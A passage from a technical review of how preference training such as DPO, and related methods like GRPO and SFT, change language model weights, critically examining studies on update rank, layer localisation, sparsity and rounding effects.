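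The learning rate can also affect the outcome of such comparisons. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA worked best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so when an experiment uses the same learning rate for both, a poor result that seems to come from LoRA's low rank may really come from the learning rate. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA across several algorithms on a model with 3 billion weights, using preference pairs built from the model's own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It tests LoRA only at rank 16, so it can't show the rank at which DPO begins to perform worse.

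Finding that rank would require training with DPO at many ranks, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and comparing the results with full fine-tuning. Huang and Galatolo tested one to eight directions and found that training was steadier with four or eight, which suggests that the rank is higher than one. But their method does not use backpropagation, so the result may not apply to ordinary DPO.

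### A sufficient rank and a chosen rank

If LoRA at rank one matches full fine-tuning, then a rank-one update exists that does the job. Full fine-tuning may still have produced something quite different. Suppose two tokens pass through a 2 × 2 matrix with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and training needs the first output for the first token and the second output for the second token to rise by a total of 2. The weight update then has to satisfy only one condition, that its diagonal entries sum to 2. Two of the many solutions are

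$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When every weight is free to change, gradient descent moves the two diagonal entries equally and leaves the others at zero. This produces the matrix on the left, which has full rank and no dominant direction. Training limited to rank one can't produce that matrix, but it can produce the one on the right, which works just as well. LoRA would therefore match the performance of full fine-tuning perfectly, but it would be wrong to conclude that full fine-tuning had made a rank-one change.

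This example shows that success with LoRA does not predict success after truncation. Truncating the left-hand matrix to one direction and scaling it up to the original norm gives a diagonal sum of 1.41, or 71% of the target. In a 4096-by-4096 version of the problem, the truncated update would reach only 1.6% of the target, although a rank-one update that meets the target would still exist.

When an update still works after being truncated and amplified, as in Cai and colleagues' DAPO models, it shows that a low-rank solution exists. Because the update came from training that could change every weight, it is better evidence than any LoRA result about what training does. It still doesn't show that the other directions had no effect.

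Ye and colleagues tested whether training a rank-one adapter with GRPO finds the same solution as the top direction from full training. The overall similarity between the two was close to zero in every layer, which would suggest different solutions. However, their printed formula for similarity takes the norm of the entrywise products of the two matrices, where cosine similarity would take the sum of those products. For matrices of this size, even two identical rank-one updates would score only about 0.001. If their code follows the printed formula, the near-zero scores don't show whether the solutions differ.

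Ye and colleagues also measured angles, which do not have this problem. The adapter's output direction consistently matched that of full training more closely than its input direction did. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think adjusts a model's outputs more uniformly than its inputs. LoRA's initialization could produce the same pattern. Under the standard setup, the output side of the adapter starts at zero and so takes its direction entirely from the gradients, while the input side starts at a random vector and may not move far from it in a short run. An adapter could then perform well even though the random seed largely determined its input direction.

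## Which layers change and which layers matter

The rank of an update describes one matrix, not how the change is spread over the layers. Researchers disagree about this spread too. Raina and colleagues saw a single direction dominate the activation shifts from about layer 22 to layer 30 of a 32-layer model. Others point to the middle layers or find changed weights throughout the model.

Some of these studies measure which layers' weights change most, some measure which layers' hidden states change most, and some test which layers training has to change to produce the new behaviour. These can be different layers. Suppose DPO changed only the weights in layer 10 of a 32-layer model. The hidden states would change from layer 10 onwards, possibly most of all at layer 32. Restoring layer 10's original weights would remove the new behaviour, so the trained model depends on the change to that layer.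 But training didn't necessarily have to change layer 10, because training only layer 15 might have worked just as well.

### Changed weights in every layer

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of unchanged weights in each layer of a DPO model and a PRIME model. The share was similar across nearly all layers and nearly all kinds of weight matrix. In 2024, Lee and colleagues had already found small changes in every layer of GPT-2 Medium after DPO.

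The exception was layer normalisation, which rescales each entry of the hidden state by a learned number called a gain. Almost none of the gains changed. Rounding could account for this, because gains start at 1 in pretraining and usually stay much larger than the entries of the weight matrices, and bfloat16 numbers are further apart at larger values. Rounding discards any change smaller than half the gap between neighbouring numbers, which is about 0.001 for a gain between 0.25 and 0.5 and more for larger gains. A weight could move only about half that far in the researchers' entire DPO run, so the stored gains could stay the same even if training moved them as far as the other weights.

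Layers can have the same number of changed weights and still change by different amounts. Suppose 20% of the weights change in each of two layers of equal size. In the first, every changed weight moves the same distance. In the second, 99% of the changed weights move that distance and the other 1% move 30 times as far. The second layer's update then has about ten times the energy (the sum of the squared changes).

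We can still infer something about size from the counts, because larger movements cross more rounding boundaries. In the earlier rounding calculation, 19% of the stored weights changed, and 80% would have changed if every weight had moved ten times as far. Similar counts therefore suggest that typical weights moved a similar distance, relative to their size, in each layer. Adam would tend to produce this pattern anyway, since it largely evens out differences in gradient size.

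Mukherjee and colleagues infer that reproducing the trained model's behaviour requires updating all the layers. The counts can't support this inference because they come from training in which every layer could change. Testing whether fewer layers are enough requires training with the others frozen.

### The size of the update in each layer

Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, measured the size of DPO updates by layer, though only for LoRA. They trained adapters on the four attention matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then combined the Frobenius norms of the four updates in each layer. The norms peaked in the middle layers of both models, and Llama had a second, smaller cluster in the late layers.

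The gradients followed a roughly similar pattern. In Qwen (layers 0 to 27), they were largest at layers 14 to 17 and smaller in the late layers. In Llama (layers 0 to 31), they were high through the early and middle layers and dropped after layer 21.

Chen, Dong and Zhang label these measurements exploratory. They recorded the gradients only up to step 95 and kept the MLP weights frozen throughout, so the profiles could differ under full fine-tuning. Anyone can compute the corresponding norms from the released checkpoints of a fully fine-tuned model such as Tülu 3, although rounding would distort the smaller changes.

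### SPINAL and the last ten layers

In *Scaling-law and Preference Integration in Neural Alignment Layers*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that DPO mostly recalibrates the last ten or so layers and largely preserves the earlier ones. Their evidence comes from SPINAL, a set of measurements they applied to aligned models from the Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

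One measurement concerns the spread of the hidden states. For each layer, they put the hidden states for a batch of 64 prompts into a matrix and compute its singular values. They then fit a power law to all but the largest tenth of them:

$$\sigma_k \approx C\, k^{-1/\alpha}$$

Another concerns how much the model's prediction changes from one layer to the next. They apply the output embeddings to each layer's hidden state as if it were the last one, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a probability distribution $p_\ell$ over tokens at each layer $\ell$. The distance between neighbouring layers is

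$$L_\ell = 2 \arccos \sum_t \sqrt{p_\ell(t)\, p_{\ell+1}(t)}$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and $\pi$ when they have no tokens in common. If one layer gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the next gives them 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.93.

In the aligned models, $\alpha$ rose and the distances shrank in layers 21 to 30. Das and colleagues interpret this as the representation becoming more concentrated while the prediction stabilizes. They also calculated from training logs that the last ten layers accounted for between 56% and 64% of the squared gradient norm. An even split in a 32-layer model would give ten layers 31%.

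What $\alpha$ means depends on which of their definitions they used. In the formula above, a larger $\alpha$ means a flatter spectrum. With $\alpha = 1$ the tenth singular value is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is almost a third. A rise in $\alpha$ would then mean the hidden states had become less concentrated. The abstract defines $\alpha$ as the reciprocal of this quantity, which would make their interpretation correct, but their step-by-step recipe follows the formula. With 64 prompts, the fit also leaves out the six strongest directions, so it can't show whether one or two directions dominate.

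Das and colleagues combine the changes in $\alpha$ and in the distances, the smoothness of the path through the last ten layers, and the gradient share into a summary score. For Phi-2, the stated formula and weights give about 0.44, but the printed score is 0.779. The other four printed scores are also far too high, although the ranking of the models is the same either way. Das and colleagues report that higher scores went with less compliance with harmful requests across ten model versions. Half of those versions are base models, for which a score defined by comparison with the base model has no clear meaning.

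Even a correct score couldn't show that the late layers changed most, because it covers only the last ten layers. Layer-by-layer curves are better evidence, and the ones for Llama 3.2 3B show the largest changes in $\alpha$ late in the model. But those curves compare Meta's pretrained and instruction-tuned releases, so the differences include the effects of other training besides preference training. Das and colleagues acknowledge this kind of confound and propose sliding the ten-layer window through the model to check where the effect is largest.

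They also replaced layers 21 to 30 of the aligned Phi-2 with random weights, which cut its score from 0.779 to 0.312. But randomising ten layers would disrupt any model, with or without preference training, so randomising ten earlier layers would have been a useful control. In their discussion, they describe the late-layer pattern as a correlation, not as proof that those layers cause aligned behaviour.

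### Peaks at different depths in different models

*GRAFT* and *MENTIS* (2026) come closer to isolating preference training because they compare instruction-tuned models with preference-trained versions of the same models. Both measure torsion, which is how the path of the hidden states turns from layer to layer. In *GRAFT*, the change after preference training was concentrated at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29 to 30, depending on the model. *MENTIS* also reports peaks at different layers across four pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

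Using one method on several models thus produces both middle-layer and late-layer peaks. However, the changes were very small; in *MENTIS*, torsion started at about 0.97 to 0.99 and shifted by 0.002 to 0.008, or less than 1%. The two papers use similar measures and the same collection of prompts, so they may not be independent. Both found that safe prompts could produce larger shifts than unsafe ones, the opposite of what Jain and colleagues found in their small artificial model.

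*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to find which layers best distinguish preferred from dispreferred responses after six kinds of training, including DPO and KTO. The best layers were mostly early-middle or middle-late. A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it. Training also had little effect on behaviour in most cases. For example, the average score of Llama-3.2-3B across eight kinds of task rose from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO.

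### Swapping hidden states between two models

Activation patching tests whether hidden states have a causal effect. Researchers run two models on the same text, replace one model's hidden states at a chosen layer with the other's, and see how the output changes. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, which have 16 layers numbered from 0 to 15. For 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's data, he measured the margin between the two responses:

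$$\log p(y_w|x) - \log p(y_l|x)$$

Patching the tuned model's hidden states into the base model raised the margin, mainly in a narrow range of middle layers around layer 8. Patching early or late layers had little effect. Hidden states from the chosen responses raised the margin, while those from the rejected responses lowered it. When the two models' hidden states were mixed, the effect grew with the tuned model's share.

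The two controls, random noise and the base model's own hidden states, had almost no effect. The second should have no effect at all if the software works, because it replaces each number with itself. The noise control is more informative, but the paper doesn't give the size of the noise.

Because a hidden state is a running sum, patching it at layer 8 also brings in the effects of training on every earlier layer. Patching at the last layer should give the base model nearly the tuned model's margin, since only the final normalisation and the output embeddings remain. If the patches covered the whole hidden state at every token, the small effect in the late layers would mean that the tuned model favoured the chosen responses only slightly more than the base model did. In that case, the peak at layer 8 could come from joining the lower half of the tuned model to the upper half of the base model.

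Patching in the other direction supports this concern. When Chaudhury put the base model's hidden states into the tuned model, the margin hardly changed. He takes this as evidence that alignment information flows in one direction. But if the tuned model relied on a bottleneck at layer 8, replacing its hidden states there should have lowered the margin.

He also fitted a LASSO regression to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer. LASSO sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so pairs with a larger distance at that layer had a smaller predicted gain. Distances in neighbouring layers are probably strongly correlated, and LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors almost arbitrarily.

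To test for low rank, Chaudhury decomposed the tuned model's hidden states at layer 9 and patched in only the four leading components. The mean effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full hidden states. Chaudhury writes in the text that these components hold about 15% of the variance, but the table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. Either way, the result describes the rank of the hidden states, not the rank of the activation shift or the weight update.

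An effect of 160 is enormous for a difference in log-probability. The margin sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so it is sensitive to length. If patching disrupted the base model and lowered the log-probability of every token by 5, the margin would rise by 160 whenever the rejected response was 32 tokens longer than the chosen one. The effect also stayed the same with four numbers per token, which can't carry much of the text's content. We might expect this if the effect came from disruption. The noise control counts against this explanation if the noise was strong enough to disrupt the model. Dividing each response's log-probability by its length would help show whether disruption caused the effect.

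It is also unclear how far the result concerns preference training. Chaudhury calls the tuned model supervised fine-tuned in one place and preference-tuned in others, and a figure caption refers to DPO. He acknowledges that the study covers only one pair of models and a small sample of one dataset.

### DPO with adapters in one block of layers

Training only certain layers tests more directly whether those layers are enough. In an extreme case, *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) freezes the whole original model and runs DPO on a single added layer. Chen, Dong and Zhang compare different placements of the same LoRA adapters. After their paper first appeared in October 2025, they found an error in how the original software separated prompts from responses. The current version reports reruns of the main experiments, with evaluations from July 2026.

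They trained each model for one epoch on 10,000 pairs from Anthropic HH and measured the DPO loss on 300 held-out prompts, using three random seeds. An untrained adapter has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.6931. This table compares four ways of placing the adapters, with the reduction in loss as a share of the reduction from adapting every layer at rank 16:

| Placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Loss | Share | Llama-3.1-8B | Loss | Share |
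|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Layers 10–18, rank 16 | 0.6769 | 85% | Layers 11–21, rank 16 | 0.6627 | 79% |
| Selected | Same as Middle | 0.6769 | 85% | Layers 9–19, rank 16 | 0.6582 | 91% |
| All | All 28 layers, rank 16 | 0.6742 | 100% | All 32 layers, rank 16 | 0.6546 | 100% |
| Matched | All 28 layers, rank 5 or 6 | 0.6856 | 40% | All 32 layers, rank 5 or 6 | 0.6684 | 64% |

Comparing Middle with All can't show whether the middle layers are special. All has about three times as many trainable parameters, so it could perform better simply because it has more capacity. If Middle came close, the reason might be that a third of the parameters is enough, whichever layers they are in.

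The Matched placement removes this ambiguity. In Qwen, Middle has nine layers of rank 16, for a total rank of 144. Matched spreads the same total over 28 layers, with rank 5 in 24 of them and rank 6 in the other four. Both have the same number of trainable parameters, 3.244 million. Under Adam, each parameter moves by roughly the same amount per step, so total movement is also similar. A difference in loss should therefore come mainly from where the parameters are.

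Middle had a lower loss than Matched in both models. The difference was 0.0086 in Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.0078 to 0.0095) and 0.0057 in Llama (0.0006 to 0.0109). This is good evidence that placement affects how well LoRA-DPO reduces its own loss. The difference between Selected and All was too small to resolve in either model.

Chen, Dong and Zhang also trained adapters in eight overlapping windows of equal width. These are the shares of All's reduction in loss that each window achieved:

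| Qwen2.5-7B layers | Share | Llama-3.1-8B layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 7% | 0–10 | 60% |
| 3–11 | 20% | 3–13 | 90% |
| 6–14 | 45% | 6–16 | 97% |
| 9–17 | 70% | 9–19 | 91% |
| 10–18 | 85% | 11–21 | 79% |
| 13–21 | 94% | 14–24 | 53% |
| 16–24 | 64% | 17–27 | 28% |
| 19–27 | 41% | 21–31 | 30% |

The best window was somewhat after the middle in Qwen and before it in Llama. The early layers were almost useless in Qwen but worked well in Llama. The Selected placement makes the models look more alike than they are, because the selection rule picks the window closest to the middle among those with losses similar to the best.

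The windows also suggest why Matched did worse. In Qwen, the early, middle and late windows achieved 7%, 85% and 41%, an average of 44%, and Matched achieved 40%. In Llama, the windows averaged 56% and Matched achieved 64%. Spreading the parameters evenly gave roughly the average of the three windows' results, so concentrating them in the best window worked better.

In both models these three shares add up to well over 100%, so different parts of the model can learn much of the same thing. Training any one of several sets of layers may be nearly enough, even if unrestricted training makes its largest changes elsewhere.

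All of these runs lasted only about 625 steps, and the losses stayed close to 0.69. After training, models using the four placements in the first table ranked only 56% to 60% of the held-out pairs correctly. The results therefore show which layers reduce the loss fastest early in training. The differences might shrink with longer training or a learning rate tuned for each placement.

Restricting the adapters to the middle layers has a practical advantage in any case, since Middle used about 18 GiB less memory than Matched and took about 19% less time per training step. One likely reason is that backpropagation can stop at the lowest layer with an adapter.

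### Lower loss without better answers

The advantage in loss did not reliably lead to better answers. On Llama, two AI judges compared responses to 1,000 prompts and both preferred Matched to Middle, by 7.6 and 8.3 percentage points, although Middle had the lower loss. They also preferred All to Selected, by 6.1 and 7.7 points.

On Qwen, one judge preferred Selected to Matched by 8.1 points, and the other judge's result was in the same direction but not clear. No evaluator found a clear difference between Selected and All. The best support for the middle layers came from a larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights, on which Middle scored 0.094 higher than Matched on a five-point scale.

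In a blind comparison of Selected and All on 120 prompts per model, annotators leaned towards All in both models, but the confidence intervals included zero. The annotators were the three researchers themselves, and they read Chinese translations, so this is limited evidence about how users would judge the English responses.

For Llama, the placement with the better DPO loss gave worse answers according to both judges. The judges compared models from only one random seed, so another seed might give a different result. But anyone who claims that the middle layers are best for preference training needs to specify whether they mean best for the loss or for the answers.

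### Removing adapters after training

Chen, Dong and Zhang also started from a model with trained adapters in every layer and switched off one third of them at a time. Switching off the middle third raised the loss most, by 0.0124 in Qwen and 0.0157 in Llama. When they kept only one third, the middle adapters preserved 77% of the reduction in loss in Qwen and 65% in Llama, while the last third preserved 29% and 13%.

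These tests concern layers that training could change, so they are better evidence than the restricted runs of what ordinary LoRA-DPO relies on. The loss depended mostly on the middle layers.

The quality of Llama's answers depended on different layers. Removing the first third of the adapters lowered an AI judge's overall score by 0.455 points on a five-point scale, while removing the middle third made no clear difference. Removing the adapters in layers 9 to 19 lowered the score by 0.258. That block shares layers 11 to 19 with the middle third, so the adapters in layers 9 and 10 may be particularly important for the answers. This inference is tentative because it comes from one training run and about 300 prompts. Adapters trained together can also depend on one another, so removing some may damage the answers in ways that training without them would not.

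### Late layers against middle layers

| Source | What it locates | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Changed weights | Nearly even in all layers |
| Chen, Dong and Zhang | Largest LoRA updates | Middle, with a late cluster in Llama |
| Das and colleagues | Changes in hidden states and predictions | 21–30 |
| Raina and colleagues | A single dominant activation shift | About 22–30 of 32 |
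| *GRAFT* | Turning of the hidden-state path | 14, 20 or 29–30 |
| Chaudhury | Effect of patched hidden states | Around 8 of 0–15 |
| Chen, Dong and Zhang | Best window for reducing DPO loss | 13–21 of 0–27 in Qwen, 6–16 of 0–31 in Llama |

Much of the conflict between findings comes from comparing different quantities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the LoRA updates were largest in the middle layers, but answer quality depended most on the first third of the adapters. A late peak in hidden states and a middle peak in weight changes could both be correct for the same model.

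The best window also differed between models. It was centred about 60% of the way through Qwen but less than 40% of the way through Llama, although the data, method and training settings were the same. Layer numbers from one model therefore shouldn't be used as a rule for others.

Differences in the behaviour studied are a less likely explanation, because Das, Raina, Chaudhury, Chen and their colleagues found effects at different depths even though they all used prompts or preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A narrower behaviour could still depend on different layers. For example, Uppaal and colleagues reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Medium by editing only the MLPs from layer 11 upwards.

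Changes in the hidden state accumulate from layer to layer, which probably explains much of the late-layer evidence. If training changes only layer 10 and each of the next 20 layers increases the resulting shift by 5%, the shift is 2.7 times as large by layer 30. The shift that Lee and colleagues found at layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium likewise came from earlier layers. In the LoRA experiments, the hidden states began to drift near the middle of the model and continued to drift through the later layers.

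The logit lens may add to this effect. It applies the output embeddings to earlier hidden states, but they are meant for the final one, so the predictions can be poor. A preference encoded in layer 12 might not appear in the lens's predictions until layer 25.

Das and colleagues found more than half of the squared gradient norm in the last ten layers. Accumulation can't explain this, because they measured the gradients of each layer's own weights. Chen, Dong and Zhang found smaller gradients in those layers, but the measurements may not be comparable, because Das and colleagues averaged over the last epoch of training, while Chen, Dong and Zhang looked only at the attention adapters early in training. A large gradient also doesn't guarantee a large change in the weights under Adam.

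Researchers could separate the accumulated effects of changes in earlier layers from the effects of changes to the late weights by applying SPINAL to a model trained with adapters only in the middle layers. Since the late weights would be frozen, any late-layer pattern would have to come from changes in earlier layers. If the pattern disappeared, that would suggest it depends on changes to the late layers. Das and colleagues propose a related test, in which training either changes only the last layers or leaves them out. The window experiments already show that training the late layers alone can reduce the loss, with the last nine layers of Qwen achieving 41% of the full reduction and the last eleven of Llama achieving 30%.

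## Whether the preference objective is the cause

A DPO run usually differs from an SFT run in much more than its loss. It starts from a model that has already had SFT, often uses a far lower learning rate, and takes fewer steps. The responses it trains on may be closer to what the model would write anyway, and the reference model discourages drift. Reinforcement learning often adds a KL penalty and gradient clipping. Any of these could make a weight change small, sparse or concentrated, even if comparing better and worse responses did not contribute to the effect.

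### The KL penalty, clipping and length of training

Mukherjee and colleagues tested several of these explanations for sparsity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, once with a KL penalty and once without. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO, which has no reference model, also leaves most weights unchanged, so the penalty is not necessary for sparsity.

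They conclude that gradient clipping matters little too, but report no separate figures for it. This result is plausible with Adam, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves its steps almost unchanged. Clipping has an effect only when it shrinks the gradients of some batches more than others.

Across 21 checkpoints from the PRIME run, the share of weights unchanged from the starting model fell early in training and then levelled off at around 80%. On average, about 7% of the weights changed from one checkpoint to the next. If a fresh random 7% had changed each time, only about 22% would have been unchanged after 21 intervals, so many of the same weights must have changed repeatedly.

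This could mean that PRIME trains a fixed subnetwork, as Mukherjee and colleagues believe. But small weights cross bfloat16 rounding boundaries more easily than large ones, so they would change repeatedly even if training moved every weight. The number of changed weights would probably also grow more slowly as training went on, because the distance a weight moves under random pushes grows only with the square root of the number of steps. In the earlier rounding calculation, a run that ends with 77% of the weights unchanged would have had 88% unchanged after a quarter of training and 83% after half.

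Mukherjee and colleagues also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which 86.0% of weights were unchanged after over 8,000 training steps, more than 20 times as many as PRIME. It had no SFT before reinforcement learning, so sparsity does not require a prior SFT stage either. The comparison with PRIME is weak evidence about duration because the two models differ in size, data and training settings.

### Does in-distribution data make updates sparse?

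Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is in-distribution data, meaning responses to which the model already gives high probability. These are the results they rely on:

| Training | Model | In-distribution, by their classification | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, with repeated sampling (RAFT++) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 69.4% |
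| Ordinary SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO | Zephyr 7B | No | 7.7% |

The paper's text gives 6.8% for Zephyr instead of 7.7%. The original table has a second out-of-distribution DPO row, for Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 6.8% as ordinary SFT, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong place.

SFT left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one case and 6.8% in another, while DPO left 81.4% unchanged in one case and about 7% in another. Taken at face value, these results mean that the loss is not the sole cause of sparsity, and that a preference loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

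There is also a mathematical reason why a model's own responses could produce smaller changes. Averaged over responses that the model samples itself, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y|x) = 0$$

Training a model on its own unfiltered responses pushes its weights back and forth at random. Keeping only the correct answers adds a consistent push towards being correct, but none towards another writer's vocabulary or formatting. In Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO run, a consistent push at every step would move a weight about 40 times as far as random pushes would. In-distribution data could therefore reduce the total weight change even under Adam.

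The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests, mainly because of Zephyr. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their out-of-distribution DPO test as DPO without prior SFT, but Zephyr's developers ran SFT on chat dialogues first. The paper does not identify the checkpoint used for the comparison. If it was the pretrained Mistral model, the difference includes the changes made by SFT, which alone could explain why the change is dense.

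SimPO followed Zephyr's recipe for its Mistral 7B Base model, with similar data but a different preference loss. At the usual tolerance, 91.4% of that model's weights were unchanged from its SFT checkpoint. Zephyr trained for more epochs, but out-of-distribution data alone can hardly explain such a large gap between the two models. The beta version of the ORPO model doesn't fit that explanation well either. It started from pretrained Mistral, with no SFT, and was trained on other models' responses, yet 76.9% of its weights stayed the same.

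The classification is also loose, because the Tülu DPO data counts as in-distribution even though many of its pairs contain only text from other models. The average log-probability that each starting model assigns to its training responses would be a more reliable measure than a yes-or-no label.

A different learning rate and number of steps could produce much of the contrast between Tülu's SFT and DPO stages. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B SFT model at a peak learning rate of 0.000005, ten times the rate for DPO. They made two passes through about 939,000 examples in batches of 128, which takes roughly 14,700 steps, compared with about 2,120 for DPO. If the weights drift at random, they move

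$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{14700}{2120}} \approx 26$$

times as far during SFT. With the same assumptions as before, the rounding formula then predicts that about 8% of the weights will be unchanged, close to the measured 6.8%. The calculation uses no information about who wrote the responses. Its inputs are rough, but it shows that in-distribution data isn't needed to explain this contrast.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes used public checkpoints because fully controlled experiments cost too much. Their test of the KL penalty compares two versions of the same training setup, but their data comparison combines different models, datasets and training settings. The data comparison is better evidence that the loss is not the whole explanation than that in-distribution data is the main one.

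None of these controls tests rank. Of the five models in the table, Mukherjee and colleagues report the rank of the update only for Tülu 3 DPO, so there is nothing to compare it with. Since rank and sparsity are independent, finding the cause of one would not identify the cause of the other.

### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the loss from the data more carefully, although their main measurements concern a model's outputs. They wanted to know why models forget fewer of their earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a set of chemistry questions, they compared four methods:

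| | Model's own responses | Fixed responses from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Good and bad responses | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, sampling new ones as training proceeds. SimPO used the SFT answers as chosen responses and incorrect answers from an external model as rejected ones.

At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce had changed the model's output distribution much less than SFT and SimPO had, and they caused less forgetting. Training on the model's own responses, rather than learning from rejected ones, therefore kept the model close to its starting point. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the penalty was not needed for this effect.

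Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result with a property of filtering. Of all the distributions that are always correct, the one left after discarding incorrect samples has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and only the first two are correct. Filtering leaves those two with probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.17, which gives a divergence of 0.51. A model that learned always to give the second answer would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be 2.30.

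Under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward provably converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof relies on sampling from the current model, so it doesn't cover DPO on a fixed dataset.

Their SimPO result suggests that a preference loss alone does not keep a model close to its starting weights, but their high learning rates limit how far this applies to ordinary DPO. They tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009, all at least 20 times the peak rate in the DPO run by Mukherjee and colleagues, and a lower rate might have kept the model closer. The loss printed in their paper also omits SimPO's usual averaging over response length.

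A small change in output can also come from a large change in the weights. In a smaller experiment with image classifiers, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.58 for the spectral norm of the weight change and 0.34 for the sum of its absolute entries. Even if on-policy training keeps outputs close to the starting model's, we can't infer the size of its weight update, let alone its rank.

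In a brief look at the weights, they found that training with 32-bit weights instead of bfloat16 gave the same performance but removed the sparsity. They also report that every algorithm produced full-rank updates. This comparison of losses is more direct than the controls by Mukherjee and colleagues, but it includes no rank figures or tolerance. Full rank also doesn't show whether one loss concentrates more of its update in a few strong directions than another.

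### The size of the update as a confounder

Training methods also differ greatly in how far they move the weights. Cai and colleagues state that updates from SFT and distillation are one to two orders of magnitude larger than those from reinforcement learning. Their table shows an even wider gap for DAPO:

| Method | Uses the model's own responses | Average norm of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | No | 21.24 |
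| SFT | No | 10.75 |
| On-policy distillation | Yes | 1.46 |
| DPO | No | 0.79 |
| DAPO | Yes | 0.01 |

The SFT norm is about 14 times the DPO norm and roughly a thousand times the DAPO norm. The DAPO norm is rounded to 0.01, so the true SFT-to-DAPO ratio could be anywhere from about 700 to 2,150.

On-policy distillation is especially informative because it doesn't use preferred and rejected responses. Its update was nearly as small as DPO's, and its top direction held 10.5% of the norm, compared with 11.4% for DPO. The two methods also gave similar results when Cai and colleagues kept only the top direction. A method without a preference objective can therefore produce an update much like DPO's.

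Cai and colleagues attribute small, concentrated updates to on-policy data and to constraints that hold the model near its starting point. DAPO had the smallest update even though they removed its KL penalty, so small updates don't require that penalty. These runs are not matched either. The SFT learning rate was 0.00001, ten times the rate for reinforcement learning, and the datasets ranged from about 10,000 preference pairs to about 100,000 worked solutions. SFT ran until the loss levelled off, and reinforcement learning ran until the reward did. The ordinary distillation result came from a public checkpoint with a different base model.

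Size matters for a comparison of rank because an update can change shape as it grows. Take two perpendicular singular directions of one matrix under gradient descent. With initial gradient $g$, curvature $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$, the movement in a direction after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{g}{\lambda}\left(1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\right)$$

After a few small steps, the movement in each direction is roughly proportional to $g$. If $g$ and $\lambda$ both equal 10 in one direction and 1 in the other, the early movement is ten times as large in the first direction and the stable rank is about 1.01. At the end of training, both movements equal 1 and the stable rank is 2, even though the loss and data are the same. A short DPO run could therefore look more low-rank than a long SFT run simply because it stopped earlier.

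Rounding can have the opposite effect. Suppose two methods each make an exact rank-one change to a 4096-by-4096 matrix, and storing the weights adds the same amount of random error to both. If the entries of one change are typically ten times as large as the error, the stored update has a stable rank of 1.01. If the entries of the other are typically a tenth as large as the error, its stored update has a stable rank of about 96.

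Dividing each update by its norm afterwards would not remove either effect, because multiplying a matrix by a constant does not change its stable rank. The rounding error would also remain.

### What supervised training does to singular values

If only preference training produced simple weight changes, supervised training should produce more complex ones. Several studies of supervised training also report simple patterns in the singular values and directions of the full weight matrices before and after training, but they do not measure the rank of $\Delta W$.

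He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and with a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In both cases, training multiplied nearly all the main singular values by about the same factor. The output matrices of the attention layers in the distilled model were an exception, with larger factors. Training also rotated the input and output directions of each matrix in nearly the same way. If the original matrix is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the trained one is approximately

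$$W_1 \approx \alpha\,(UQ)\,\Sigma\,(VQ)^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is the common factor and $Q$ the common rotation.

A weight update that fits this description can have almost any rank. With no rotation and $\alpha = 1.01$, the update is 0.01 times the original matrix, so it has the same rank and stable rank as that matrix. With $\alpha = 1$ and a rotation of only two directions with different singular values, the update has rank two.

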